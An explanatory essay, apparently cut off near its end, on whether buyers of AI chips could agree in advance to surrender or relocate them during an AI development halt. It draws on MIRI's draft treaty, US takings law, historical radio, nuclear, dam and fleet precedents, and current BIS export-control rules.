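# Agreeing in advance to surrender AI chips: sale, licensing, registration and export conditions

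## What does it mean to agree to give up an AI chip before buying it?

AI chips are specialised processors that companies, universities and governments use to train and run AI systems. Training a leading model takes thousands of them, and very few firms can make them, so several groups that want to slow or stop dangerous AI development propose controlling the chips. A practical difficulty with all these plans is that a government that signs an agreement to halt AI development has to supervise privately owned chips whose owners never promised to cooperate.

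One possible answer is a surrender clause, a term that a seller or government attaches to a chip at sale, licensing, registration or export. It obliges the holder to hand over the chip, or move it to a monitored site, if a defined event occurs. The buyer knows about this duty when paying for the chip and agrees to it before any emergency. Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for such a clause, so its contents must be inferred from the plans for a halt and from ordinary property, contract and licensing law.

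### What a halt would ask of chip owners

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, has drafted a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban large training runs and monitor the chips capable of performing them. Article V covers gathering the chips.

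The article applies to clusters of chips, housed together or networked to work together, with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip that performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Three of the usual eight-chip H100 servers in one building would be covered, but two would not, because their capacity is exactly 16 H100-equivalents.

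The number 16 is based on training time. Scher and colleagues want to monitor training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations and prohibit those above 10<sup>24</sup>. On fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of that size could therefore run small experiments, but would find a prohibited run impractical.

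Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to find every cluster above the threshold, list its location, chip types, quantities and serial numbers, and move it into a declared facility open to inspectors. States would update the list at least every 90 days. Any later transfer of chips would need 14 days' notice and approval from the coalition's technical body. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction.

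The effect on an owner depends mostly on the cluster's size. A large data centre could stay where it is, under private ownership, with monitors on site. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to secured facilities, and their owners would keep using them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this is very burdensome, since cloud customers already work that way. Access would be similar, but cloud customers chose the arrangement and may run what they like within the provider's terms, whereas these owners would also face limits on what they could train.

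Relocation means moving a chip while its owner keeps title and perhaps remote use. Surrender means handing over the chip, losing possession and usually title. The MIRI draft relies almost entirely on relocation and involves surrender only in exceptional cases. MIRI explains that the coalition's council might require "relinquishment of AI hardware" after a confirmed violation, and that a state that withdrew from the agreement would have to send its covered clusters abroad or render them inoperable. These duties fall on states, which would still need a legal way to impose them on the companies that own the hardware.

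Scher and colleagues decided against requiring every chip to be registered. They ask only for reasonable efforts to monitor sales, because they expect few chips to remain unaccounted for once states have catalogued the clusters, and they count on whistleblowers to expose anyone who assembles a new cluster. Other plans go further. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes unique identifiers and a chip registry the first phase of an international chip agreement, and Plan A, a US–China roadmap described in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), aims to track 98.5% of chips.

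No government has adopted any of this. When the MIRI draft appeared in the IASEAI conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still conceded that the political will for it did not exist.

### An owner with 64 chips

A small American company that bought eight servers with eight H100s each would have 64 H100-equivalents, four times the MIRI threshold. The servers would cost about $2 million at 2025 prices, or nearer $2.6 million at the $40,000 a chip given in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. On the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use for 16 chips, the servers could reach the monitored level of training in under two days and the prohibited level in about six months, so a halt could not safely exclude the company.

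The chips would still be easy to overlook because they draw only about 45 kilowatts, which no satellite would pick out. For clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents, Scher and colleagues rate mandatory reporting, compensation programmes, sting operations and black-market monitoring as very useful, and tracing chips through sales records as only somewhat useful. Their appendix allows two years to find all the clusters in this band, which is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in Article V.

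### Taking the chips afterwards, or agreeing beforehand

If the company has made no promise before the agreement enters into force, officials must find it, order it to move its servers, and settle what it is owed, while doing the same for every other small owner in the country. Scher and colleagues suggest that American implementation "might run through" the constitutional power to take property and pay for it. They also outline gentler programmes, in which a government buys chips outright or uses subsidised electricity to encourage owners to house their chips at monitored sites while keeping control of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar approach for the period before any agreement, in which universities and small startups receive tax incentives or infrastructure support for placing their chips in large data centres.

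Scher and colleagues doubt, however, that voluntary submission could ever give enough assurance, since some owners would refuse and each great power would suspect the other of hiding chips. A surrender clause is meant to get around this by moving the choice to before the purchase. A company can refuse the clause by not buying the chips, but it is bound once it buys them.

Officials would mainly gain a record, made at the time of sale, of who holds which chips and what they have agreed to do with them. The company would gain some predictability, so it could keep backups, write its customer contracts with the surrender clause in mind, and bargain for a lower purchase price.

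A clause covers only chips sold after it is introduced. This is a clear weakness, because Scher and colleagues explicitly reject plans that monitor only new production. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if those chips become a small share of the world's total. A clause therefore could not replace the search for chips already sold. It could reduce the number left to find, since AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years, but the size of the reduction would depend on how long before a halt the clause came into use.

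### What a clause would have to contain

A workable surrender clause must specify which chips it covers, what triggers it, what the holder must then do, the price, whether it binds later owners, and the remedy if a holder refuses.

It is hard to decide which chips the clause should cover, because a seller deals in individual chips while Article V applies to clusters. The firm that sells our company its first two servers cannot know that six more will follow from other suppliers. The clause could cover every chip above a performance threshold, which is simple but would include people who own only one. Or it could take effect only when a holder's total passes 16 H100-equivalents, which requires somebody to keep count. Scher and colleagues say that the threshold of 16 might have to fall to 8, and a buyer who accepted the duty at 16 has not obviously accepted it at the lower number.

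The trigger is the event that makes the duty to surrender the chip take effect. A treaty's entry into force is easy to verify, but a dangerous development could come well before the treaty is signed. A clause that lets an official declare an emergency can take effect sooner, but the buyer has to trust the official. Buyers would probably also pay less if the trigger were vague, because they would have to guess the odds of losing the chip.

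The clause should specify whether the owner must surrender the chip or relocate it, by what deadline, and to what destination. The price could be nothing, a fixed sum, an amount that falls as the chip ages, or market value on the day. Relocation might involve no purchase price, only transport and hosting costs, but a chip loses some of its value when its owner may no longer use it for large training runs, even if they still own it.

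An ordinary contract binds the people who made it, so if the company resells two servers, its promise to surrender them does not automatically pass to the buyer. A regulator who controls transfers could solve this by approving a sale only if the new owner accepts the same duty. The existing plans already include this control. The MIRI draft requires approval of transfers, and under Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, customers would need the government's permission to resell chips.

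The drafters could make the remedy a fine, a court order for seizure, the loss of a licence or, if the hardware allows it, an on-chip control that disables the chip.

These terms can be attached to a domestic sale, an operating licence or an export licence. For a domestic sale, they could go in the seller's contract or in a registration that the law requires of the buyer. A government would grant an operating licence to whoever runs a data centre. Older licensing regimes for other equipment offer possible models, but a company with eight servers in a back room might never need such a licence. An export licence is the government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, issues these for AI chips. A condition in an export licence can apply to foreign buyers before they have the chip,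 though enforcing it afterwards requires action in another country.

### When the government has to pay

Much of the legal interest in a surrender clause comes from the Takings Clause of the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment, which says that private property shall not "be taken for public use, without just compensation". The government may take property, but it must pay the owner.

Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023) describes two ways that takings cases begin. The government may start proceedings itself, essentially admitting that it owes compensation, and the dispute is then usually about the amount. Or it may act without admitting a taking, and the owner sues for compensation. In that kind of suit, the type of interference matters a great deal. When a rule only limits how owners use their property, courts normally weigh its economic effect,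 the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. When the government physically takes or permanently occupies property, it must pay, even if it takes or occupies very little. In 1982, the Supreme Court found a taking where a law made landlords accept cable television equipment that occupied about one and a half cubic feet of a building's exterior.

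Most of these disputes concern land, but the closest case for chips is about raisins. A federal scheme required growers to turn over part of their crop to a reserve. Justia's *Horne v. Dep’t of Agriculture* (2015), a summary of the Supreme Court's decision, describes this requirement as "a clear physical taking" because the growers had to give up actual raisins. The syllabus in U.S. Reports' *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* gives the general rule that the government must pay for personal property it takes, just as it must for real property. A server is also personal property, so we can reasonably assume, for the sake of argument, that the government would have to pay our company if it made the company surrender its 64 chips without any prior terms.

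Relocation is less certain. The company would still own its servers and could log in to them, which makes the order look more like regulation. But the government would be deciding where the servers physically sit. The Supreme Court has also been strict about brief physical intrusions. In 2021 it required compensation for a law that let union organisers onto farm property for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year.

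Just compensation usually means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. For the company, that is what eight used servers would sell for, which may be well below the original $2 million. Compensation generally does not include knock-on losses such as a cancelled contract or a delayed product. In one exception, the government seized a laundry for the duration of the Second World War, and the Court made the government pay for the customers the business had lost.

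A buyer has notice of a legal limit on property if they knew, or could have known, about it when they acquired the property. The Congressional Research Service explains that even a severe restriction on land may not be a taking if it was already a legally enforceable limit on the title before the owner acquired it. Applied to chips, the argument would be that the company never bought an unconditional right to keep its servers during a halt, so a government that requires their surrender takes nothing the company had.

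*Horne* is also the main reason to doubt this. The government had defended the raisin reserve as a condition of taking part in an orderly market, and the lower court had accepted that growers could avoid it by planting something else. The Supreme Court disagreed, ruling, in Justia's summary, that selling produce across state lines is not a "benefit" that the government may withhold until growers give up constitutional protection. If buying a computer chip is likewise not a government benefit, the clause could still set who must hand over what, and by when, but the Treasury would have to pay for the 64 chips.

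## Have licences carried a duty to give up equipment before?

American licences have carried duties to give up equipment since at least 1912. Congress has required them in licences for radio stations, nuclear material and hydroelectric dams, and shipowners and airlines accept similar duties in return for public money. Congress wrote none of these laws with AI in mind, so they are only analogies for chips. The radio licence is the oldest and the closest in form to a surrender clause, and the government has used its powers under it on a large scale.

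### The radio licence of 1912

The Radio Act (U.S. Congress, 1912) barred anyone from sending radio messages across state or national borders without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. Section 2 required every licence to provide that the President, "in time of war or public peril or disaster", could close the station and have its apparatus removed, or could let a government department use or control the station. The Act's sentence on these powers ended with the words "upon just compensation to the owners".

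The licence had other terms similar to those a chip scheme would need. It recorded who owned the station, where it stood and enough detail to estimate its range, and it did not allow the owner to use the apparatus at any other station. It was subject to regulations under later Acts and treaties, so a licence holder in 1912 accepted rules that did not yet exist. Anyone who operated without a licence could be fined up to $500 and forfeit the equipment.

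The Act covered stations that were already running when it passed. Their owners had no duty to give up their equipment when they bought it, but they needed a licence to keep using it, and the licence imposed that duty. An operating licence for AI chips could likewise cover chips already sold, which a clause in a sales contract cannot. The owners of those chips could fairly object that they had no notice of the duty when they bought them.

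It is unclear whether the promise of compensation applied to everything in the sentence or only to stations that the government used or controlled. The *United States Radio Act of 1927*, which replaced the Act, suggests the second reading, because it set out a procedure for paying owners for "such use or control" but none for stations that the President merely closed. A government carrying out a halt on AI would mostly want chips to stop running, and would have no need to use them itself. The closest parallel in the radio law is therefore the power to close stations, for which the promise of payment was least clear, though an owner could still claim under the Constitution.

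### What happened to the stations in 1917

President Woodrow Wilson used the power on April 6, 1917, the day the United States declared war on Germany. His *Executive Order No. 2585* (U.S. State Department, 1917) cited the 1912 Act, directed the government to take over the stations the Navy needed, and allowed it to close all the others. Wilson left enforcement to Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels.

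The Navy took over 59 commercial stations, according to an editors' note to *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson* (1917). At the start of 1917, it was running 55 coastal stations of its own. *Engineering Bureau WWI* lists the private stations seized, including the transpacific stations of the Federal Telegraph and Marconi companies and a German-owned transatlantic station on Long Island.

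Amateurs were far more numerous, and the Navy treated them differently. *War!* (1917), published in QST, the magazine of the American Radio Relay League (ARRL), reprints the order they received. They had to lower their aerials, disconnect and disable their sets, and return a form confirming this. Anyone who did not return it promptly could expect an investigation. QST reported that tens of thousands of aerials were coming down. According to an article from CIMSEC, a maritime security organisation, Wilson went further on April 30 and ordered the removal of all apparatus from stations that the Navy did not need. Amateurs could not operate again until November 1919, a year after the fighting ended, according to ARRL's *Centennial of Amateur Radio Blackout for World War I*.

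The small company with 64 chips has more in common with these amateurs than with Marconi. Officials could not visit every amateur on the first day, so they told owners to disable their own equipment and sign a form confirming it. This was reasonable for radio, because neighbours could see an aerial and a distant listener could hear a transmission. The League also offered its members' help in finding secret stations. Eight servers in a back room are much harder to notice, and an owner could switch them back on after returning the form. Moving chips is more burdensome than disabling them in place, but inspectors can check that they have been moved.

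The takeover also had lasting effects on the commercial owners. Captain Linwood Howeth writes in his *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963) that naval officials cited wartime necessity to justify buying Federal Telegraph's stations, then bought American Marconi's coastal stations. By December 1918, the Navy had bought all but four of American Marconi's stations, according to the Evening Post's *Marconi Wireless* (1918). One congressman complained that Daniels had spent public money on the purchases after a House committee had declined to approve them. Wilson agreed to return the stations to their owners on March 1, 1920, but by then the government owned most of those on the coast.

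The licence term allowed temporary control, and the Navy used that time to negotiate permanent ownership. A surrender clause that provides for the chips' return would need to specify when they will be returned and whether the government may offer to buy them before then.

### Disputes about the trigger

The radio companies objected much more to loosening the conditions for a takeover than to the wartime duty itself. In 1916, officials drafted a bill that would have let the President close or take over stations at his discretion, even without a war or disaster. American Marconi replied, in Howeth's account, that it had already offered its whole organisation to the government for emergencies and saw no reason to extend the power to peacetime. The House committee shelved the bill in January 1919.

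A trigger can also be too narrow. In September 1914, when the United States was still neutral, the government closed Marconi's station at Siasconset, Massachusetts, because the company would not accept censorship. A war in Europe was not obviously a "public peril" in Massachusetts. A newspaper report quoted alongside The Electrical Experimenter's *War and the Radio Amateur* attributes the closure to Wilson's authority as commander in chief. The report does not mention the licence.

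In 1927 Congress widened the conditions under which the President could act to include a threat of war, any national emergency and the need to preserve neutrality, once he had issued a proclamation. The drafters of a chip clause would face the same choice. The clause could take effect when a treaty enters into force, which might be too late, or when an emergency is declared, which chip owners could object to as Marconi did.

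### What the licence term added

Wilson needed no new law to take over the radio stations, but the 1912 Act did not cover telephone and telegraph companies, so he needed one to take over their networks. Congress passed it in July 1918, and he took control at midnight on July 31, almost sixteen months after the declaration of war. The delay may partly reflect how little the government wanted these networks earlier.

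Radio owners had accepted a takeover term in their licences and telephone companies had not, but their rights to payment were much the same. The 1918 resolution, reprinted in Bulwinkle's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941), entitled owners of both wire and radio systems to just compensation. The President would decide the amount, and an owner who disagreed would receive 75% of it at once and could sue for the rest. On this evidence, advance consent let the government act faster but did not make the takeover cheaper.

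The 1927 Act came closer to requiring owners to give something up. Every applicant had to sign a waiver of any claim to a frequency based on having used it before. Licences lasted no more than three years for broadcasters and five for other stations, and nobody could transfer one without written consent. The waiver applied only to the airwaves, so owners kept their transmitters, and the government still had to pay to use them. A chip buyer has nothing that corresponds to the frequency, so a similar waiver would have to cover the equipment itself, which Congress did not attempt in 1927.

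Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 kept the power and is still in force. President Franklin Roosevelt issued an order on the use and control of radio stations on December 10, 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Eight days later, Bulwinkle, reporting for a House committee, recommended extending the power to telephone and telegraph lines. He pointed out that the country had several thousand independent telephone companies and that negotiating with each would take too long. Officials could make the same argument if they had to deal with thousands of small chip owners.

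Congress made the extension in January 1942 by giving the President the power directly rather than through a licence. This weakens the case for a surrender clause, since a legislature able to require one could also pass a takeover law. A licence would still provide a list of owners and clear notice of the duty before an emergency.

Since 1951, the power in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606* has also covered devices that emit radio waves and could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Congress worried that an enemy might navigate by them, so it defined the equipment by what it could do, much as a performance threshold would define covered chips. The section's penalties are a poor model for drafters, because a company that disobeys faces a fine of at most $5,000 unless it meant to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. An individual can go to prison for a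 year, but the fine alone would hardly persuade a company to part with $2 million of servers.

### Nuclear material, first leased and then owned

Unlike the radio companies, which owned their transmitters, the companies that ran American nuclear reactors did not own their fuel until 1964. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms operate reactors under licence, but the government kept title to all "special nuclear material", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. An amendment note in the U.S. Code's *Inalienability of licenses* shows that this included material a private reactor produced as well as the fuel it consumed. The Atomic Energy Commission leased fuel to the operators for a yearly fee based on its value.

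This is an example of retained title, in which the supplier or the state stays the legal owner and the user only leases or holds the item. Retained title makes surrender much simpler, because the government doesn't have to buy back property it already owns. Congress allowed private ownership in 1964 and phased out leasing to power reactors over the following years.

It kept a right to take the material back, which the Act calls recapture. Section 183, printed in the U.S. Code's *Terms of licenses*, makes every licence "subject to the right of recapture or control". Section 53, in *Domestic distribution of special nuclear material*, applies the same condition to the material itself. A later holder therefore receives the material with the duty already attached, which deals with the resale problem that a sales contract leaves open. A chip law could copy this by making the duty a condition of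 possessing a covered chip, whoever sold it.

The conditions for recapture are unusually strict. Section 108 (*Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency* in the U.S. Code) allows it only after Congress itself has declared a war or national emergency and the Commission, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has then found recapture necessary for the common defence. The Commission may then send people into a plant to collect the material, suspend licences, or order a facility to operate.

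Congress has not declared war since 1942, and presidents, not Congress, have declared the national emergencies of recent decades. The recapture right therefore appears never to have become available. A chip clause with this trigger would reassure owners, but it would do little in a crisis that developed faster than Congress could act.

The law requires just compensation for "any damages caused by the recapture", according to the full sentence in FindLaw's *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency*. While the government owned the fuel, those damages would presumably have included the cost of an idle reactor but not the value of the uranium. A utility that owns its fuel today would surely claim for both. No recapture seems to have happened, so courts have had no occasion to decide what the damages cover.

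### Dams that the government may take back

For dams, the main trigger is the expiry of the licence. Under the Federal Power Act, which began as a 1920 law on water power, a licence to build a hydroelectric project lasts up to 50 years. When it expires, section 14 lets the United States take over the project and run it. The government pays the owner's net investment (roughly the original cost less certain deductions) or the fair value, whichever is lower. If it does not take over, the owner or somebody else can receive a new licence, and the existing owner continues on yearly licences until the matter is settled.

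The United States appears never to have taken over a dam under this section, so it provides no experience of collecting equipment from an unwilling holder. Owners have normally applied for new licences and kept operating. The right may still have had some influence, because an owner seeking renewal knows that the government could take over the dam instead, but this is hard to measure.

A fixed date still has practical advantages. A dam owner can plan to recover the investment before the licence ends, and nobody needs to decide whether an emergency exists. The equivalent for chips would be a duty to return them after, say, five years, when they have lost most of their resale value. This would keep old chips from passing to untracked owners, but it would not help with a sudden halt.

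The Act also contains an emergency power that is closer to a surrender clause. Under *16 U.S.C. § 809*, the President may take possession of a licensed project to make explosives or munitions, or for any other purpose involving the nation's safety. The government may keep it as long as the President thinks necessary and must then return it. Compensation for the use is based on a reasonable peacetime profit, so an owner cannot charge the higher prices a war might bring. Drafters of a chip clause may want a similar rule, since announcing a halt could sharply raise or lower chip prices.

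### Ships and airliners on call

Shipowners and airlines are different because the government pays them to be available. In a national emergency, the Merchant Marine Act of 1936 allowed the government to requisition ships owned by American citizens for just compensation. Owners who had taken a construction subsidy also accepted a contract that limited the price the government would pay. In the Second World War, the War Shipping Administration requisitioned almost the entire American ocean-going merchant fleet. The newer Maritime Security Program pays the owners of about 60 privately run ships several million dollars a year for each ship. In return, they agree to provide the ships and related services when the Defense Department needs them.

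Airlines make a similar bargain through the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Their contracts commit particular aircraft to one or more of three stages of call-up, with more aircraft at each stage. In return, they get access to the military's peacetime passenger and cargo business. When the military calls up the aircraft, the airlines still own them, supply the crews and are paid for the flights. The government activated the fleet for the Gulf War in 1990 and 1991, the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and the evacuation from Afghanistan in 2021, when it called on 18 aircraft from six airlines.

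An airline that dislikes these terms can refuse them and keep flying, losing only the military business. A radio company in 1912 could not lawfully send messages between states without accepting the licence. Consent to a call-up contract is therefore more convincing than consent to the radio licence. Like other voluntary schemes, though, a call-up contract for chips could miss the owners a government most needed to reach, because they could decline the subsidy.

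Staged duties could still be useful. Owners might have to report their chips and pause large training runs at the first stage, relocate the chips at the second, and surrender them at the third. Officials could then act early without seizing anything, and owners would have to surrender their chips only in the most serious case.

### What these owners received, and chip buyers do not

In most of these cases, the owner received something from the government along with the duty. Radio stations needed frequencies, which are scarce because two nearby stations on the same wavelength interfere with each other. Daniels argued in his unsent letter that nobody could own any part of the medium. Dam builders needed a stretch of river. Reactor operators needed fuel that only the government could supply in the early years. Shipowners and airlines wanted public money or contracts.

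AI chips lack the first two of these features. One company's cluster does not interfere with another's, and buying a chip does not use up a public channel or river. Private firms design and make the chips, and buyers pay the market price. Large data centres compete for grid connections, but a company with eight servers hardly affects the supply. A government could create the third feature by subsidising chip purchases or offering cheap electricity to owners who accept a surrender clause, but the clause would bind only those who took the offer.

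The law on nuclear material since 1964 is the best precedent for imposing a surrender duty on companies that received no public benefit in exchange. It lets private companies own the material, but Congress kept the government's right to take it back because the material is dangerous and important for defence. Supporters of a surrender clause can argue that the most powerful AI chips deserve the same treatment. The comparison is imperfect because government plants still enriched the uranium in 1964 and nobody could lawfully hold the material without a licence. Congress also promised compensation when the government takes material back, so the precedent gives little support to surrender without payment.

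## What can a US export licence demand, and could it demand a chip back?

US export rules can already control what a foreign buyer does with an AI chip long after delivery, and they can bind people who took no part in the original sale. BIS could therefore build most of a surrender clause from existing rules, but not the requirement to surrender the chip. Some exports must be returned, but these are mostly goods the exporter still owns, and BIS does not appear to have ever made a foreign buyer give up a lawfully bought chip.

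Suppose the American company with 64 chips sells its eight servers to a firm in Malaysia. The company has needed a licence for such a sale since November 2026, so BIS could attach a condition to the licence.

### Whom a licence binds

Congress gave BIS its main powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS uses them through the Export Administration Regulations, which set out which goods need a licence, for which destinations and uses. The regulations cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country, so it can happen without the chip being moved.

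The regulations apply to the item wherever it goes, so foreign companies must follow them too. They also cover many chips made entirely abroad with American technology. BIS kept this rule for advanced chips in November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a covered chip stays covered after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign server.

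A licence authorises only the transaction the exporter described in its application. BIS can add conditions, and the Act expressly allows it to impose them on foreign persons as well as Americans. Under section 750.7 of the regulations, the exporter must send the conditions in writing to everyone who has to follow them, and BIS can require a signed acknowledgement. Anyone who then breaks a condition violates the regulations.

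If the Malaysian firm later sells two of the servers to a neighbour who has signed nothing, the sale still needs its own authorisation because it is an in-country transfer. BIS can grant that authorisation on the same terms, which gives it control over resale that an ordinary sales contract does not provide.

A separate prohibition bars people from buying, storing, servicing or even using goods if they know that somebody earlier in the chain broke the rules. BIS relied on this in May 2025, when it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" the regulations (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). BIS advised companies to check with their supplier that the chips had all the necessary authorisations.

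The maximum civil penalty for a violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. On servers worth $2 million that would be $4 million, compared with the $5,000 fine for most companies that disobey a takeover order under the radio law. Wilful violators can go to prison for up to 20 years, and BIS can cut a company off from American exports.

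Under section 750.7, if BIS later relaxes its controls so that an item no longer needs a licence, the conditions on the old licence stop binding both the exporter and the foreign buyer. AI chips age quickly, and governments tend to loosen controls on older models. A surrender condition could therefore lapse while the chip was still capable of contributing to a prohibited training run, unless BIS changed the regulation to keep the condition in force.

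### What revocation does to goods already delivered

BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. Revocation stops future shipments, but it does not undo a completed export or require the buyer to return anything.

In August 2025, for example, BIS announced that in 120 days it would withdraw the standing permission under which Samsung and SK Hynix received American equipment at their chip factories in China. The machines already in the factories stayed there, and BIS said it intended to license what the companies needed to keep the existing factories running, but not to expand or upgrade them.

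The Malaysian firm would be in a similar position if BIS revoked the licence after delivery. It might be unable to get replacement chips, and it would still need permission to resell the servers, but it could keep running them. If a government wanted the servers moved, it would need to have imposed that duty as a condition before the sale.

### What exporters must promise before selling to China

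Until January 2026, BIS's default was to refuse applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips, if the exporter meets a list of requirements.

Several of these conditions protect American customers. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips meant for the United States. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory must also test samples in the United States before export to confirm the chips' performance. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial interest in the sale.

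The remaining requirements concern the buyer. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening customers, and list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and four other countries, plus Macau. Mondaq (2026) reports that a buyer offering AI as a service also has to make further commitments, including that it will not transfer model weights without disclosing it. (Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.)

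Most of this work is finished before the chips leave the United States. The buyer's promises about customers and security continue afterwards, but they concern how the chips are used, and the published requirements do not include giving the chips back. Supporters of a surrender clause can still cite the rule. If BIS can make a licence depend on the supply of chips to American buyers, it could plausibly make one depend on the foreign buyer agreeing to move the chips during a halt. However, an exporter can meet a supply requirement with figures from its own records, while a surrender clause depends on someone overseas keeping a promise years later.

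### New duties for chips already installed

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 goes further and applies to chips that foreign data centres have already installed. It mainly targets remote access, because Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could rent time on them in other countries.

Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from Macau, or from any country under a US arms embargo, including China, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS calculates a chip's score by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 15,832, so 758 of them pass the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). That is about 47 times the size of the clusters that the MIRI treaty would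 cover. The Malaysian firm's 64 chips would score only about one million.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever uses them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list. In the first five countries, a recipient whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States is exempt if the supplier reports the shipment to BIS. The American company could therefore move the servers to its own office in Malaysia without a licence under this provision, but it would need one to sell them to a Malaysian firm.

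The rule can require a licence for chips that are already installed. According to the preamble of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), if a data centre starts providing significant computing power to the restricted companies after the original export, the owner, the operator or "other party making the transfer" must get a licence. This applies even if the servers do not move or change hands. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the requirement covers whoever possesses the equipment, even if they had no part in exporting it.

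Data centres that were already serving these companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, and applying by then is not enough. Those that keep serving them without one "face future export restrictions". BIS lists no duty to return the chips or remove them from the building, and the law firms that have analysed the new data-centre section describe it as a duty to get authorisation. An operator that fails to get a licence would have to drop the customer or risk losing future supplies, but apparently it could keep the chips and rent them to somebody else.

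BIS took a similar approach to installed chips earlier in the year. On May 31 it published guidance saying that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also needed licences to receive advanced chips. One industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of these chips might already have reached such companies. But the guidance did not require existing data centres to stop using their chips, or service providers to stop maintaining them, according to NewsX (2026).

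The November rule makes that reassurance harder to rely on. BIS now maintains that a 2023 control has always covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, including when that company is the data centre's main remote user. It urges anyone who violated that control to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims about past deployments "contestable". If BIS is right, some operators hold illegally exported chips, and the prohibition on using such goods could apply to them once they know it. That would put pressure on them to give up the chips, but only because of a past violation.

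### How the November rule passes a duty on

Two features of the November rule would be particularly useful in a surrender clause.

When a supplier ships covered chips without a licence, it must tell the recipient which later uses would require one and who would have to get it, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that this notice must be in writing. The new rule also ended the worldwide licence requirement created by the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, so many sales to allied countries need no licence. A surrender condition on a licence would not cover those chips, but BIS could ask suppliers to include a surrender notice with them. A notice is weaker than a signed agreement, but it would make it difficult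 for a buyer to claim not to have known about the surrender terms.

The rule also offers a way to count chips an owner has bought from several suppliers. BIS adds up the computing power the restricted companies can use across "linked data centers" and expects suppliers to ask how a data centre screens its customers. If the data centre refuses to answer, BIS presumes the supplier knows about the prohibited use. A surrender clause that took effect at 16 H100-equivalents could apply the same presumption to a buyer who refused to disclose its other chips.

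The counting rules are already causing confusion. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the rule does not define the "significant volume" of computing power that existing operators may no longer supply without a licence. It also leaves unclear whether an operator must add together the capacity it provides to separate restricted customers. A large cloud company can pay lawyers to work this out, but the owner of eight servers would need a clause that gives a plain number and explains what to count.

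### Trusted data centres and where they kept their chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security has also tried giving trusted companies easier access to chips in return for stricter terms. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended an existing scheme for approved buyers to data centres, so that a supplier could ship to an approved data centre without a separate licence for each order.

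The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split the scheme in two. Under one part, companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get a single approval to build data centres across most of the world, but they had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied or partner countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). A company that fell below 75% would have had to move chips, buy more for its sites in those countries, or lose its approval. This condition comes closer to a duty to relocate chips than anything in the current chip rules.

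BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, along with the data-centre scheme. The general scheme for approved buyers still exists, and BIS could add a surrender clause to it. A company would agree to relocate its chips during a halt in exchange for faster deliveries before one. Small buyers would have little reason to apply, since a licence for a single order is less trouble than an approval process designed for regular customers.

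### Exports that have to come back

Export law requires exporters to bring some items back. The best-known requirement is in section 740.9 of the regulations, which lets companies send certain items abroad temporarily without a licence, such as tools for an overseas job or equipment for a trade fair. The exporter must bring the items back as soon as practicable, normally within a year, unless they are used up or destroyed in the course of the work. An exporter who wants to leave them abroad must get permission from BIS.

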